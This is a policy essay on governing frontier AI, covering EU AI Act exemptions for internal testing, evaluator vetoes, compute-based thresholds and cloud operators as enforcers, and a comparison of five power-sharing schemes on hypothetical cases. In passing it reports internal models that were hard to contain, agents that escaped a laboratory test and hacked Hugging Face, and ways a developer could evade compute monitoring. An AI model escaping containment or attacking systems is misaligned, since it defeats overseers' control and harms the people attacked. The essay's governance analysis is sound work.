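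Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. The article, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

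These are employees' opinions, and outsiders can't tell how representative they are or what the tests measured. But the report is consistent with what investigators found at OpenAI, and Anthropic conceded the main point in its reply. If safety problems delay releases while training continues, the gap between internal and public models will widen, and evaluators who see only models that are about to be released will know less each year about the models companies have internally.

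### Whether European law covers internal tests

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers to examine a frontier model, but the AI Act's exemption for research and testing may keep it from using them on a model that was never for sale. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. The agents reached the real world, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that an escape from a laboratory test isn't such a trial.

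The two models in the attack may also have different legal positions. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, while the agents were running. If OpenAI offered it in the EU from that date and it counts as a model that poses systemic risk, the company had a duty to reduce those risks and report serious incidents. It is less clear whether the research model was covered, because the act's preamble says the duties don't apply to a company's own model used for "purely internal processes", provided that these aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product might count as essential to it, but one used only in hacking tests probably wouldn't.

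By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Reuters said Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If the exemption covers these incidents, Europe's regulator can examine a model that millions of people use but not the more dangerous one that helped to build it.

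### A veto or only a voice

Evaluators can currently report their findings to the developer and, within limits, to the public. The argument for giving them a veto is that companies can ignore advice when a launch is worth billions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on decisions.

Evaluators make mistakes, which is one reason for caution about giving one of them a final veto. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and an evaluator correctly judges 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones. It would block nine dangerous models and nine safe ones, so half its vetoes would be mistakes, and it would let one dangerous model through. If a second evaluator with the same accuracy checked the 18 blocked models, and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, it would clear about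 eight of the nine safe models and confirm about eight of the nine dangerous ones. This favours a short hold, during which somebody else checks the model, over a final veto by one evaluator. The second check only helps if its errors are unrelated to the first one's, and evaluators who use the same AI model to read the evidence may well make the same mistakes.

If evaluators could veto a product, developers would also have far more reason to look for lenient ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims rest on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they select. It proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and provide funding. Like the common fund Anthropic suggested, this would reduce developers' influence over evaluators, but somebody would then have to stop companies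 from capturing the clearinghouse.

Liability is another problem, because a company could sue an evaluator for revenue lost when it vetoed a safe model, and victims could sue it for clearing a dangerous one. A six-person team from a nonprofit couldn't pay either claim. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an American case that raised a similar problem with accountants, Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make careless auditors liable to everyone who relied on their work, fearing "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Legal immunity would protect the evaluator, but it would let a private group stop a company's business with no duty to pay for its mistakes. It would be better to give that power to a public agency, because courts can review its decisions.

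The US National Transportation Safety Board shows how much an investigator can achieve without the power to enforce its recommendations. It investigates air crashes and can demand evidence, but it can't ground an aircraft. The Transportation Department must answer its recommendations within 90 days. Manufacturers help establish the facts but don't write the conclusions. People who sue for damages can't use the board's report as evidence, so companies have less reason to fight its wording. AI evaluators currently have none of these powers or protections. They see only what the developer agrees to show them, and the developer can redact what they publish.

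The board investigates accidents after they happen, and it works partly because another agency can act on its findings. A frontier evaluator would need a way to get action sooner. It could report an urgent danger directly to a regulator, which could order a short hold on the model and arrange a second check. Apollo suggests that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove, which would help the regulator decide. "The company monitors every agent it runs internally" is much easier to check within a week than "the risk is acceptable". The hold would have to cover internal use as well as release, because otherwise the developer could comply and still use the model internally, where the danger arose.

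## Whether chip and data-centre operators can enforce limits

If a regulator ordered a company to stop using a model internally, the regulator would need a way to check whether the company had obeyed. It could send inspectors or ask whoever owns the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so the owner is usually another company, which knows how many chips they are using and can turn those chips off.

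Computing power is also easier to control than anything else a developer needs. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm for almost nothing, and researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. But a chip can only be in one place, and very few companies can make the best ones. Training a model with 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would take about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip that came out in 2022, running for 90 days. This assumes that each chip, which can do about 10^15 operations a second, might reach 40% of that in practice. The chips would cost nearly $1 billion and use as much electricity as a town, so both the chip seller and the power company would notice.

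### What an operator could do

An operator could check who its customers are, as banks do, which would make it harder for a sanctioned company to rent chips through a front. It could also report large training runs. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between them. During pretraining, thousands of chips exchange results constantly, which looks quite different from chips answering separate users. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot, because the model spends much of the time producing answers, just as it does for paying customers. A developer could also split a run between operators, though slow connections between sites would make this less efficient. If five operators each supplied 2 × 10^25 operations, each would be below a reporting threshold of 10^26, so a regulator would have to add up the computation from all five.

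Cutting off a customer is technically simple. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit that had reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its servers. Microsoft said it hadn't looked at the customer's content, and it acted only after The Guardian reported on the surveillance. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon. An operator may therefore learn about misuse late, and its refusal achieves little if a competitor accepts the customer.

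Operators could also vouch for records of how customers use chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer log every job it runs, including the chip-hours, user and model, and then publish the share of its computing power that goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share is 66% without a limit. With a limit, it is 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

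Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but think better auditing could keep the error to about 6%. For a developer with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% would be 60,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. An operator's bills would help because they give a total the developer can't alter, although they don't show what the chips were doing.

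### What the law asks of operators

The main AI statutes impose few duties on operators. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act regulate companies that develop models or bring them to market, not those that rent out the machines. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required anyone operating a computing cluster to have written policies for its largest customers, according to a summary on LegiPlex. The operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train a model covered by the bill, and be able to shut down the machines promptly. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, said after the attack on Hugging Face that Governor Newsom should have chosen the original version, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

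In 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but hadn't finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

Operators must obey sanctions and export law. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned them that they might need a licence to rent out chips if they knew a customer would use them to train a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. But an operator that sees only how many chip-hours a customer uses will often not know what they are for. None of these rules requires an operator to tell officials that an American developer has started a large training run.

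### Who can switch off a hosted model

When a developer runs its own model on rented machines, the developer can stop it by shutting down the software, and the operator can stop it by cutting off the machines. The developer has less control when a cloud company sells access to the model through its own service. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, Amazon runs a copy of Claude on machines that Anthropic can't access. Anthropic can withdraw its permission, but it needs Amazon to shut the copy down, so in a dispute it would have to rely on its contract.

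Amazon alone couldn't take Claude off the market by refusing to host it, because Google and Microsoft also offer it. Amazon could do more damage by withdrawing the chips Anthropic uses for training, since a developer can't quickly replace tens of thousands of them. Anthropic had no way to shut Claude off on the Pentagon's systems.

### How a threshold ages

A reporting duty for operators would need a threshold, and most existing laws base theirs on the number of computing operations used in training. California and New York set it at 10^26. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. These numbers are easy to write into a contract or a law, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power.

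In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate how quickly the computing power needed for a given capability falls. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then used the equation C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability and F is the number of operations in its training. The value of k shows how much capability rises with more computing power if methods stay the same, and better methods raise b. They found an average k of 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computing power needed therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

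At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The number of operations will drop below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. The table shows the results for other rates, using the same H100 chips and 90-day run as before.

| Yearly improvement | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | H100s needed after two years |
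|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 50 times | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 13 |

The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, mostly because the Llama families give different values of k. The Llama 2 models imply about a fourfold improvement a year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply a 20-fold improvement. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post, suggests a still higher figure for developers matching what others have already achieved. Its author accepts that newer models may look too good because their developers trained them for the tests.

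Ho and colleagues also assume that better methods help equally at every scale. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many help much more in large runs than in small ones. A secret project with 900 chips might therefore gain less from a new method than Google would, so the last column probably overstates how easy it is to hide. It would still be unwise for a regulator to assume no improvement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold improvement a year and still concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more computing power to detect the same capability.

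### What Anthropic's figures add

The threshold has started to miss important models, including most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Kaplan put their training at under 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning, and many used considerably less. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is estimated at about nine times the threshold, so the law can treat two competing models quite differently.

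California's act probably still applies to Anthropic, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the act requires a public report only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic could legally launch many of its other models without a report.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figures very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal would make new training methods public, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If smaller clusters are enough, secret projects are easier and a pause can't last as long. Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities need. Anthropic said "most" models, so Fable and Mythos may have used more. Nesov guesses that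 Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that an equally capable model would now take about 10^26. If so, California's threshold would have been about right for Fable's first release and would be borderline for an equally capable model a few months later.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because researchers need chips to find out which new ideas work. A limit on single training runs could therefore miss a dangerous model, while a limit on all the computing power a company uses for research could still slow the company down. This favours something like Dean and Larsen's accounts over a threshold for single runs, though accounts are much harder to check.

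### Moving the line

California's legislators expected their threshold to become outdated, but they left it hard to change. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that they removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the act covers. The act instead requires the California Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If the sixfold estimate is right and lawmakers take two years to act, a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger will be 36 times too high by the time they finish. The EU's approach is better because the Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament and can add a model that falls below it.

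Californian officials also have to decide what the 10^26 threshold is for. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that as chips get cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold without being near the frontier. The state would have to raise it to keep covering only the leaders, or lower it to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability. The act tells the department to aim for models "at the frontier", but its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too. A fixed level of danger seems the better target, because a biological weapon is just as harmful if the model that helped to make it was behind the frontier.

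The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that they currently can't, and an operator's records would be one of the few independent ways to check. But a lower operations threshold probably wouldn't have made the Hugging Face attack reportable. Pho reports that, according to the state, the attack didn't meet the act's reporting threshold. The act mostly counts incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm.

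### Where the chips are

A handful of companies own most of the world's AI computing power, but supervising its use is harder than that suggests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of it probably doesn't go to frontier AI. It serves many other customers, and a regulator who watched only the leading developers would miss a large training run by one of those customers. Epoch AI expects the top developers' share to grow a great deal within a few years, which would make supervision simpler.

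The chips sold each quarter have had about 2.5 times as much total computing power as those sold a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability also falls to a sixth each year, the chips sold in one year could train about 15 times as many such models as those sold the year before.

The United States uses its position in the supply chain to limit what China can buy. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. In January 2025 the Biden administration added caps on chip exports to most other countries, but the Trump administration dropped them that May. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a fairly powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

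The controls seem to have had some effect. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, and China could connect several smaller data centres.

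A lead in chips also keeps a particular capability from China only temporarily. A training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take Huawei's site about 14 months with the same methods, but only about 10 weeks if the run started a year later with methods six times as efficient. American developers would have advanced further by then, so the controls can preserve their lead without stopping China from reaching any given level of dangerous capability. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, a loophole that the House's bill on remote access would help to close.

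### Investors, rivals and licence holders

An operator that cut off a dangerous developer would usually harm its own finances. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. If Microsoft later refused to run a Claude model, it could lose some of that revenue and reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic. Amazon and Google also have stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

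Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build their own models, so they may have the opposite incentive, to find a competitor's model dangerous. Amazon's warning about Fable in June may have been sincere, but officials couldn't tell from the warning itself. The two incentives don't reliably cancel out, because an operator might be lenient while its investment is doing well and become strict once its own model is losing customers. If its contracts let it refuse service whenever it judged a model unsafe, it could slow a rival down without offering the published reasons or appeal that critics demanded from the Commerce Department.

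Operators depend on governments too. Nvidia needs licences for its Chinese sales, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Read literally, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's social media post against Anthropic would have required Amazon and Google to stop supplying the company with computing power. Both continued to supply it, but a formal order would be much harder to ignore than a post.

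Cloud providers can cut off a foreign customer over sanctions that the customer's own country hasn't imposed. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU, but not India, imposed sanctions on Nayara. Microsoft restored the services within about two weeks, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

The large operators therefore add little as an independent veto. They are more likely to give the governments that control them a quick way to enforce a decision, including a bad one. A government could stop a developer by sending an order to the company that hosts its computing, and the developer might not see the order or know how to challenge it. A law that used operators to enforce limits should give the developer notice and a fast appeal. It should mainly require operators to provide records, and leave the decision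 to stop a run to a public body that has to give reasons. Even such a law would work better for OpenAI and Anthropic than for Google, which owns its data centres and designs its own chips. A regulator would have to send its own inspectors to count Google's chips, because there is no separate operator to ask.

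## Five divisions of power tested on four hard cases

Developers, officials, evaluators, allied governments and cloud companies each know things about a frontier model that the others don't, and each might misjudge it for some reason of its own, so any sensible system will have to combine several of them. Five ways of doing so recur in the debate. None does best in all four cases below, so the choice depends partly on which failure a reader most wants to avoid.

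### Who would hold what

Under developer discretion, companies make the decisions and choose whether to invite auditors. Under government discretion, officials can override a company whenever they think national security requires it, and anyone who objects has to go through the ordinary courts.

A statutory regulator can stop a model only on grounds listed in a law. It relies on independent evaluators who work inside the companies, and its orders lapse after seven days unless a judge with security clearance extends them. Under wide dispersion, many developers publish their weights, so everyone with a copy controls that copy. Under shared international control, several countries jointly own the leading models and vote on them, as Intelsat's members did with satellites. A director can stop a model for three days while the members arrange a vote.

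These versions are simplified, and the deadlines are illustrative. Each cell of the table lists who decides, who can veto the decision and who hears an appeal, in that order.

| Decision | Developer discretion | Government discretion | Statutory regulator | Wide dispersion | Shared international control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Developer / its board / nobody | Developer / officials / ordinary courts | Developer / regulator / fast court | Each developer / nobody / nobody | Members' vote / large minority / tribunal |
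| Set safeguards | Developer / its board / nobody | Developer / officials / ordinary courts | Developer / regulator / fast court | Each copy's holder / nobody / nobody | Members' vote / large minority / tribunal |
| Deploy internally | Developer / its board / nobody | Developer / officials / ordinary courts | Developer / regulator / fast court | Each developer / nobody / nobody | Members' vote / large minority / tribunal |
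| Grant access | Developer / its board / nobody | Officials / nobody / ordinary courts | Developer / regulator / fast court | Each copy's holder / nobody / nobody | Members' vote / large minority / tribunal |
| Withdraw | Developer / its board / nobody | Officials / nobody / ordinary courts | Developer or regulator / judge, after seven days / fast court | Each holder, for one copy / nobody / nobody | Director, then members' vote / large minority / tribunal |
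| Permit military use | Armed forces / developer / nobody | Officials / nobody / ordinary courts | Armed forces, within a statute / developer, by declining to sell / fast court | Armed forces, with their own copy / nobody / ordinary courts | Members' vote / large minority / tribunal |

The regulator in this version has no say over military use. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a similar separation for the oversight board of a national AI project. The board would supervise the training and internal use of the largest models but stay out of strategic decisions about what to do with them. The paper acknowledges that a perfect divide may not be possible.

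Some people in the industry want a milder regulator than the one in the table. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of offering them in the United States (Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei all support independent testing and a US-led body but disagree about the US government's role. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to any regulator that the White House controls.

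### The Digital Gorilla

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) is the most general attempt to balance these powers. They count four kinds of actor in society: people, the state, companies and some AI systems. They don't claim that AI is conscious or a person. They call something an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it. A bank's fraud detection system that freezes accounts would qualify.

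Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues then list how each actor can check the others. People can vote, strike or refuse to use a product. The state can regulate companies and ban an AI system or order it switched off, while companies can lobby the state and limit what their models do. AI systems can weaken the state by changing faster than it can regulate them. Like James Madison, who helped design the US constitution, they want some powers held centrally and others spread out. The central measures include oversight bodies that can demand evidence and a list of decisions AI may not make, such as criminal sentencing. They would spread power through competing developers, authority that expires unless somebody renews it, and a right for local communities to refuse an AI system.

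The table falls short of this scheme because the public directly holds none of the rights in it. Austin (2026) makes this objection in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, citing a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause to put safeguards in place. A local right of refusal would help a town that didn't want AI in its police force, but would do little about a training run whose effects could reach every town.

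Another assumption in the table is that "developer" means a person at the company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that companies should list the decisions they will never delegate to AI agents, which might include large training runs, internal deployments and shutdowns. They would also explain how they keep staff from rubber-stamping agents' proposals, and disclose any case where an agent made a decision on the list. Without such a list, a company could formally hold the right to make a decision that its AI agents were actually making.

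The main weakness of *The Digital Gorilla* is that it doesn't say which check prevails when two conflict, or how quickly the conflict must be settled. The paper warns of "governance theater, where committees proliferate but decisions stall", and proposes keeping the central bodies small and giving them real authority. But the delay a check causes also depends on the rule for using it.

### Two consents or one objection

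Under a consent rule, nothing happens until two parties agree. In American nuclear missile crews, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe them, two officers must turn two keys at the same moment, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. Under a stop rule, work continues unless somebody objects. On a Toyota production line, any worker can halt the whole factory by pulling a cord. Either party can block an action under both rules, but if one of them says nothing, the action is blocked under a consent rule and goes ahead under a stop rule.

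Suppose two reviewers each fail to finish on time in 20% of cases, each is right 90% of the time when they do finish, and their errors are unrelated. Under a consent rule, a dangerous model gets through only if both finish and both are wrong, a chance of (0.8 × 0.1)², or about 0.6%. Under a stop rule, it gets through whenever neither objects in time, a chance of (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)², or about 8%. But the consent rule would hold up 48% of harmless models, compared with 15% under the stop rule.

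Each rule can also be abused in its own way. A party whose consent is required can delay a decision without ever giving a reason. A party that can only stop a decision by objecting has to act openly, but a single corrupt or stubborn objector can still block it. From 1652, any member of Poland's parliament could end a session and cancel the laws it had passed by objecting, and neighbouring powers learned to bribe a single member.

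Nuclear licensing shows how much money can be lost when the second consent isn't settled before construction. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* explains that within the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licensing boards deal with individual plants and the commission makes the final decision on appeals. But a plant also needed an evacuation plan, which usually required local government's cooperation. At Shoreham on Long Island, the county and the state refused to take part in evacuation planning after construction was well advanced. The commission granted a full-power licence in 1989, but by then the owner had agreed to close the plant, which had cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially. Local electricity customers paid much of that cost.

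Like a reactor's builder, a frontier developer would want to know, before it spends the money, who must agree. But unlike a reactor, a model can be copied, and the people at risk from it could be anywhere, so they may not know they are at risk, as a reactor's neighbours do.

If one official can order a model shut down alone, the order will be quick but easy to abuse. Requiring a second signature reduces that risk but slows the order. As a compromise, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. This suits actions that people can undo, such as taking a hosted model offline. The case for requiring two consents beforehand is much stronger for publishing weights, because that can't be undone.

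### A dangerous ability halfway through training

A developer is 60 days into a 90-day training run of a hypothetical model, M, when its staff discover that M can plan and carry out an attack on a power grid. The managers want to finish the run and add safeguards afterwards.

Under developer discretion, the managers can decide within the hour. Auditors may hear about it later if their agreement covers unfinished models. The managers can be wrong with nobody to correct them, and the public suffers most of the harm if M escapes or somebody steals it. Under government discretion, officials can decide nearly as fast once they know, but nobody has to tell them. Under wide dispersion, no outsider has the right to stop the run, and if the developer later publishes M, everyone gets the ability too.

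The 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on a company's own staff to report bad news. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when new flight software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing had no duty to share the result. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. The software later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

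Democratic staff wrote that report, but the Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, also found that these employees lacked enough independence. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* describes a panel of outside safety experts who wanted improvements but opposed dismantling delegation, which they considered part of the world's safest aviation system. Both assessments can be right, because delegation can work well for familiar technology and fail for a new component that the agency doesn't understand. Nearly everything in a frontier model is new in that sense, and a model, unlike an aircraft that is still being designed, may be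 dangerous before it is finished.

Drug regulation offers a better model for work in progress. An American company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after sending its plans to the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency orders a hold. Selling the drug requires approval, so the agency uses a stop rule for experiments and a consent rule for sales. Large trials often have a committee of outsiders who see the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early. *Certified Safe* (2024) draws on aviation and drug regulation to propose a series of approval gates that an AI developer must pass, each with one or two key documents.

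The comparison with drugs fails in two ways. A drug can't leave the laboratory by itself, and drug regulators usually know what a successful trial should measure. Requiring approval also harms some people who never appear in a trial. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that ever since Congress tightened the law in 1962, critics have argued that strict review keeps useful medicines from patients.

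With a statutory regulator, an evaluator inside the company reports M's new ability the same day, and the regulator orders a hold. Developers save a model's progress regularly during training, so engineers can resume from the last saved version. During the hold, a second team tests that version, and the judge decides whether the danger justifies a longer hold. Unless the judge extends it, the order lapses after seven days, by which time the developer has lost about 8% of its schedule and paid for idle chips.

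Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who should set the criteria and who should decide whether an internal model is safe enough to help build its successor. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation but finds this sort of requirement more practical than a ban on self-improving AI. The statutory regulator answers his questions most clearly. It also does best in this case, as long as its evaluators are already inside the company, because without them it would learn about M too late.

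It also has to be willing to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Switzerland's bank supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers, but never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023. Shared international control could be nearly as good, since the director can stop the run for three days. But the members who then vote have all paid for M, and some may fear falling behind a rival country.

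### An order to withdraw on secret evidence

M is now on general release. Officials tell the developer that intelligence shows M is a serious threat. They order the developer to take it offline everywhere and refuse to disclose the evidence. Anthropic faced something similar in June 2026.

A developer with full discretion can ask for proof and keep M running until it gets some. If the intelligence is sound, the delay leaves M's potential victims at risk. Under government discretion, M is offline by evening. If officials are mistaken, it could stay offline for months, and the developer and its customers would bear the losses. Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits.

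Wide dispersion protects people best if an order is mistaken or malicious and worst if it is right, because officials can shut down only the services they can find. Under shared control, the director can take M offline at once, but the officials then have three days to persuade other governments. They may prefer losing the vote to revealing a source.

The statutory regulator would also take M offline on the first day. A judge with security clearance would then review the evidence, and how much that review helps depends on whether anyone argues the other side. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists in secret, usually hears only from the government. In roughly its first three decades, it rejected about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications, though it made officials revise some others. In 2019 the Justice Department's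 inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The judges had approved all of those applications because most of what they knew came from the government.

British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns. After seeing the evidence, the advocate usually can't discuss it with that person. This would be a serious handicap for an AI company, because its engineers are the people most likely to notice that a supposedly unique ability also exists in five other models. The court would need independent engineers with clearance, or permission to clear a few of the developer's own.

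An American company has some right to see the unclassified evidence against it. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown Ralls that evidence and let it respond. The ruling came 22 months after the order. A wind farm site keeps most of its value for that long, but a frontier model would have been superseded several times.

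Secrecy will get harder to manage if the regulator does its job well. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that if one body tested every leading model, its findings would be security secrets and it would become a prime target for spies. If it guarded those secrets too cautiously, it could turn into an arm of the intelligence agencies.

In this case, the statutory regulator is best at stopping abuse or error without ignoring a real threat, because both sides get a decision within a week. Government discretion does better only when the evidence is correct but too technical or incomplete to convince a judge.

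### A use the developer refuses

The armed forces want to use M to combine purchased phone location data with other records and pick out people to question. No law forbids this. The developer refuses, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026.

Developer discretion gives the clearest protection to the people under surveillance. The company can refuse the same day, and the armed forces must find another supplier or go without. But nobody can overrule a company that refuses something the country urgently needs, and soldiers or civilians might be harmed by its mistake. Under government discretion, officials can compel the company immediately. If they are wrong, the people under surveillance are harmed, probably without ever knowing.

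Under wide dispersion, the refusal hardly matters, because the armed forces can run an open model and remove any safeguards. Under shared control, several governments would vote on the request. The vote could stop an abuse by one of them, but it might take weeks, and a country at war would be tempted to ignore the result.

American states met a similar refusal over execution drugs. In 2011 Hospira, the only American manufacturer of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped making it. The company had planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that none would be used in executions. Other drug companies later restricted sales too. Some states postponed executions, then used different drugs or passed laws to hide their suppliers, and in 2024 Alabama used nitrogen gas. The refusals delayed some executions and forced the states to make new choices, some of them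 in public, but didn't end them. They also deprived American hospitals of a useful anaesthetic. The comparison probably exaggerates a single AI company's power, since the Pentagon had other suppliers.

The statutory arrangement works well here only if legislators have already decided the question. If a law bans this use of location data, the armed forces can't get it from any supplier. If a law permits it, the developer may still decline the contract, but officials have a stronger argument for buying elsewhere. If no law covers it, the regulator can't help, because military use is outside its powers.

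*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) separates the question of who may release a dangerous capability from the question of who may authorise a particular action with it. Disputes like this tend to merge the two. The paper adds that some proof of the action should remain afterwards. It is mainly about businesses, but applied to the armed forces, its approach would let the developer choose what to sell, while a named commander would answer for each use and inspectors could read the records.

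In this case, developer discretion works best against an abusive government, and government discretion works best for a legitimate operation that can't wait. Deciding by statute is the most democratic option, but it is available only on subjects where the legislature has managed to pass a law.

### Hospitals lose a model overnight

Two hundred Canadian hospitals use M to read scans and summarise patients' records. The US government limits M to Americans at midnight, and the hospitals lose access by morning. European and Indian organisations lost access to Anthropic's models in much the same way in June.

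Doctors can still read scans, but more slowly, so the first people harmed are patients, who have to wait longer. Under government discretion, the hospitals can ask their own government to complain, and may wait weeks. Under developer discretion, this order would not exist, but the company could still withdraw M for its own reasons, and the hospitals might get whatever notice their contract promised. A statutory regulator in Washington would have to give reasons within a week, which helps if American law lets a foreign hospital bring a case. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allies will be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

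Aviation partly solves the problem of depending on another country's regulator by letting each country ground aircraft in its own airspace. After the second 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, the FAA saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. By 12 March, authorities in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded it. The FAA followed the next afternoon, after Boeing showed it similarities between the two flights that had crashed. Only 74 of the 387 aircraft in service belonged to American airlines, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The countries that moved first therefore protected many passengers before the FAA acted.

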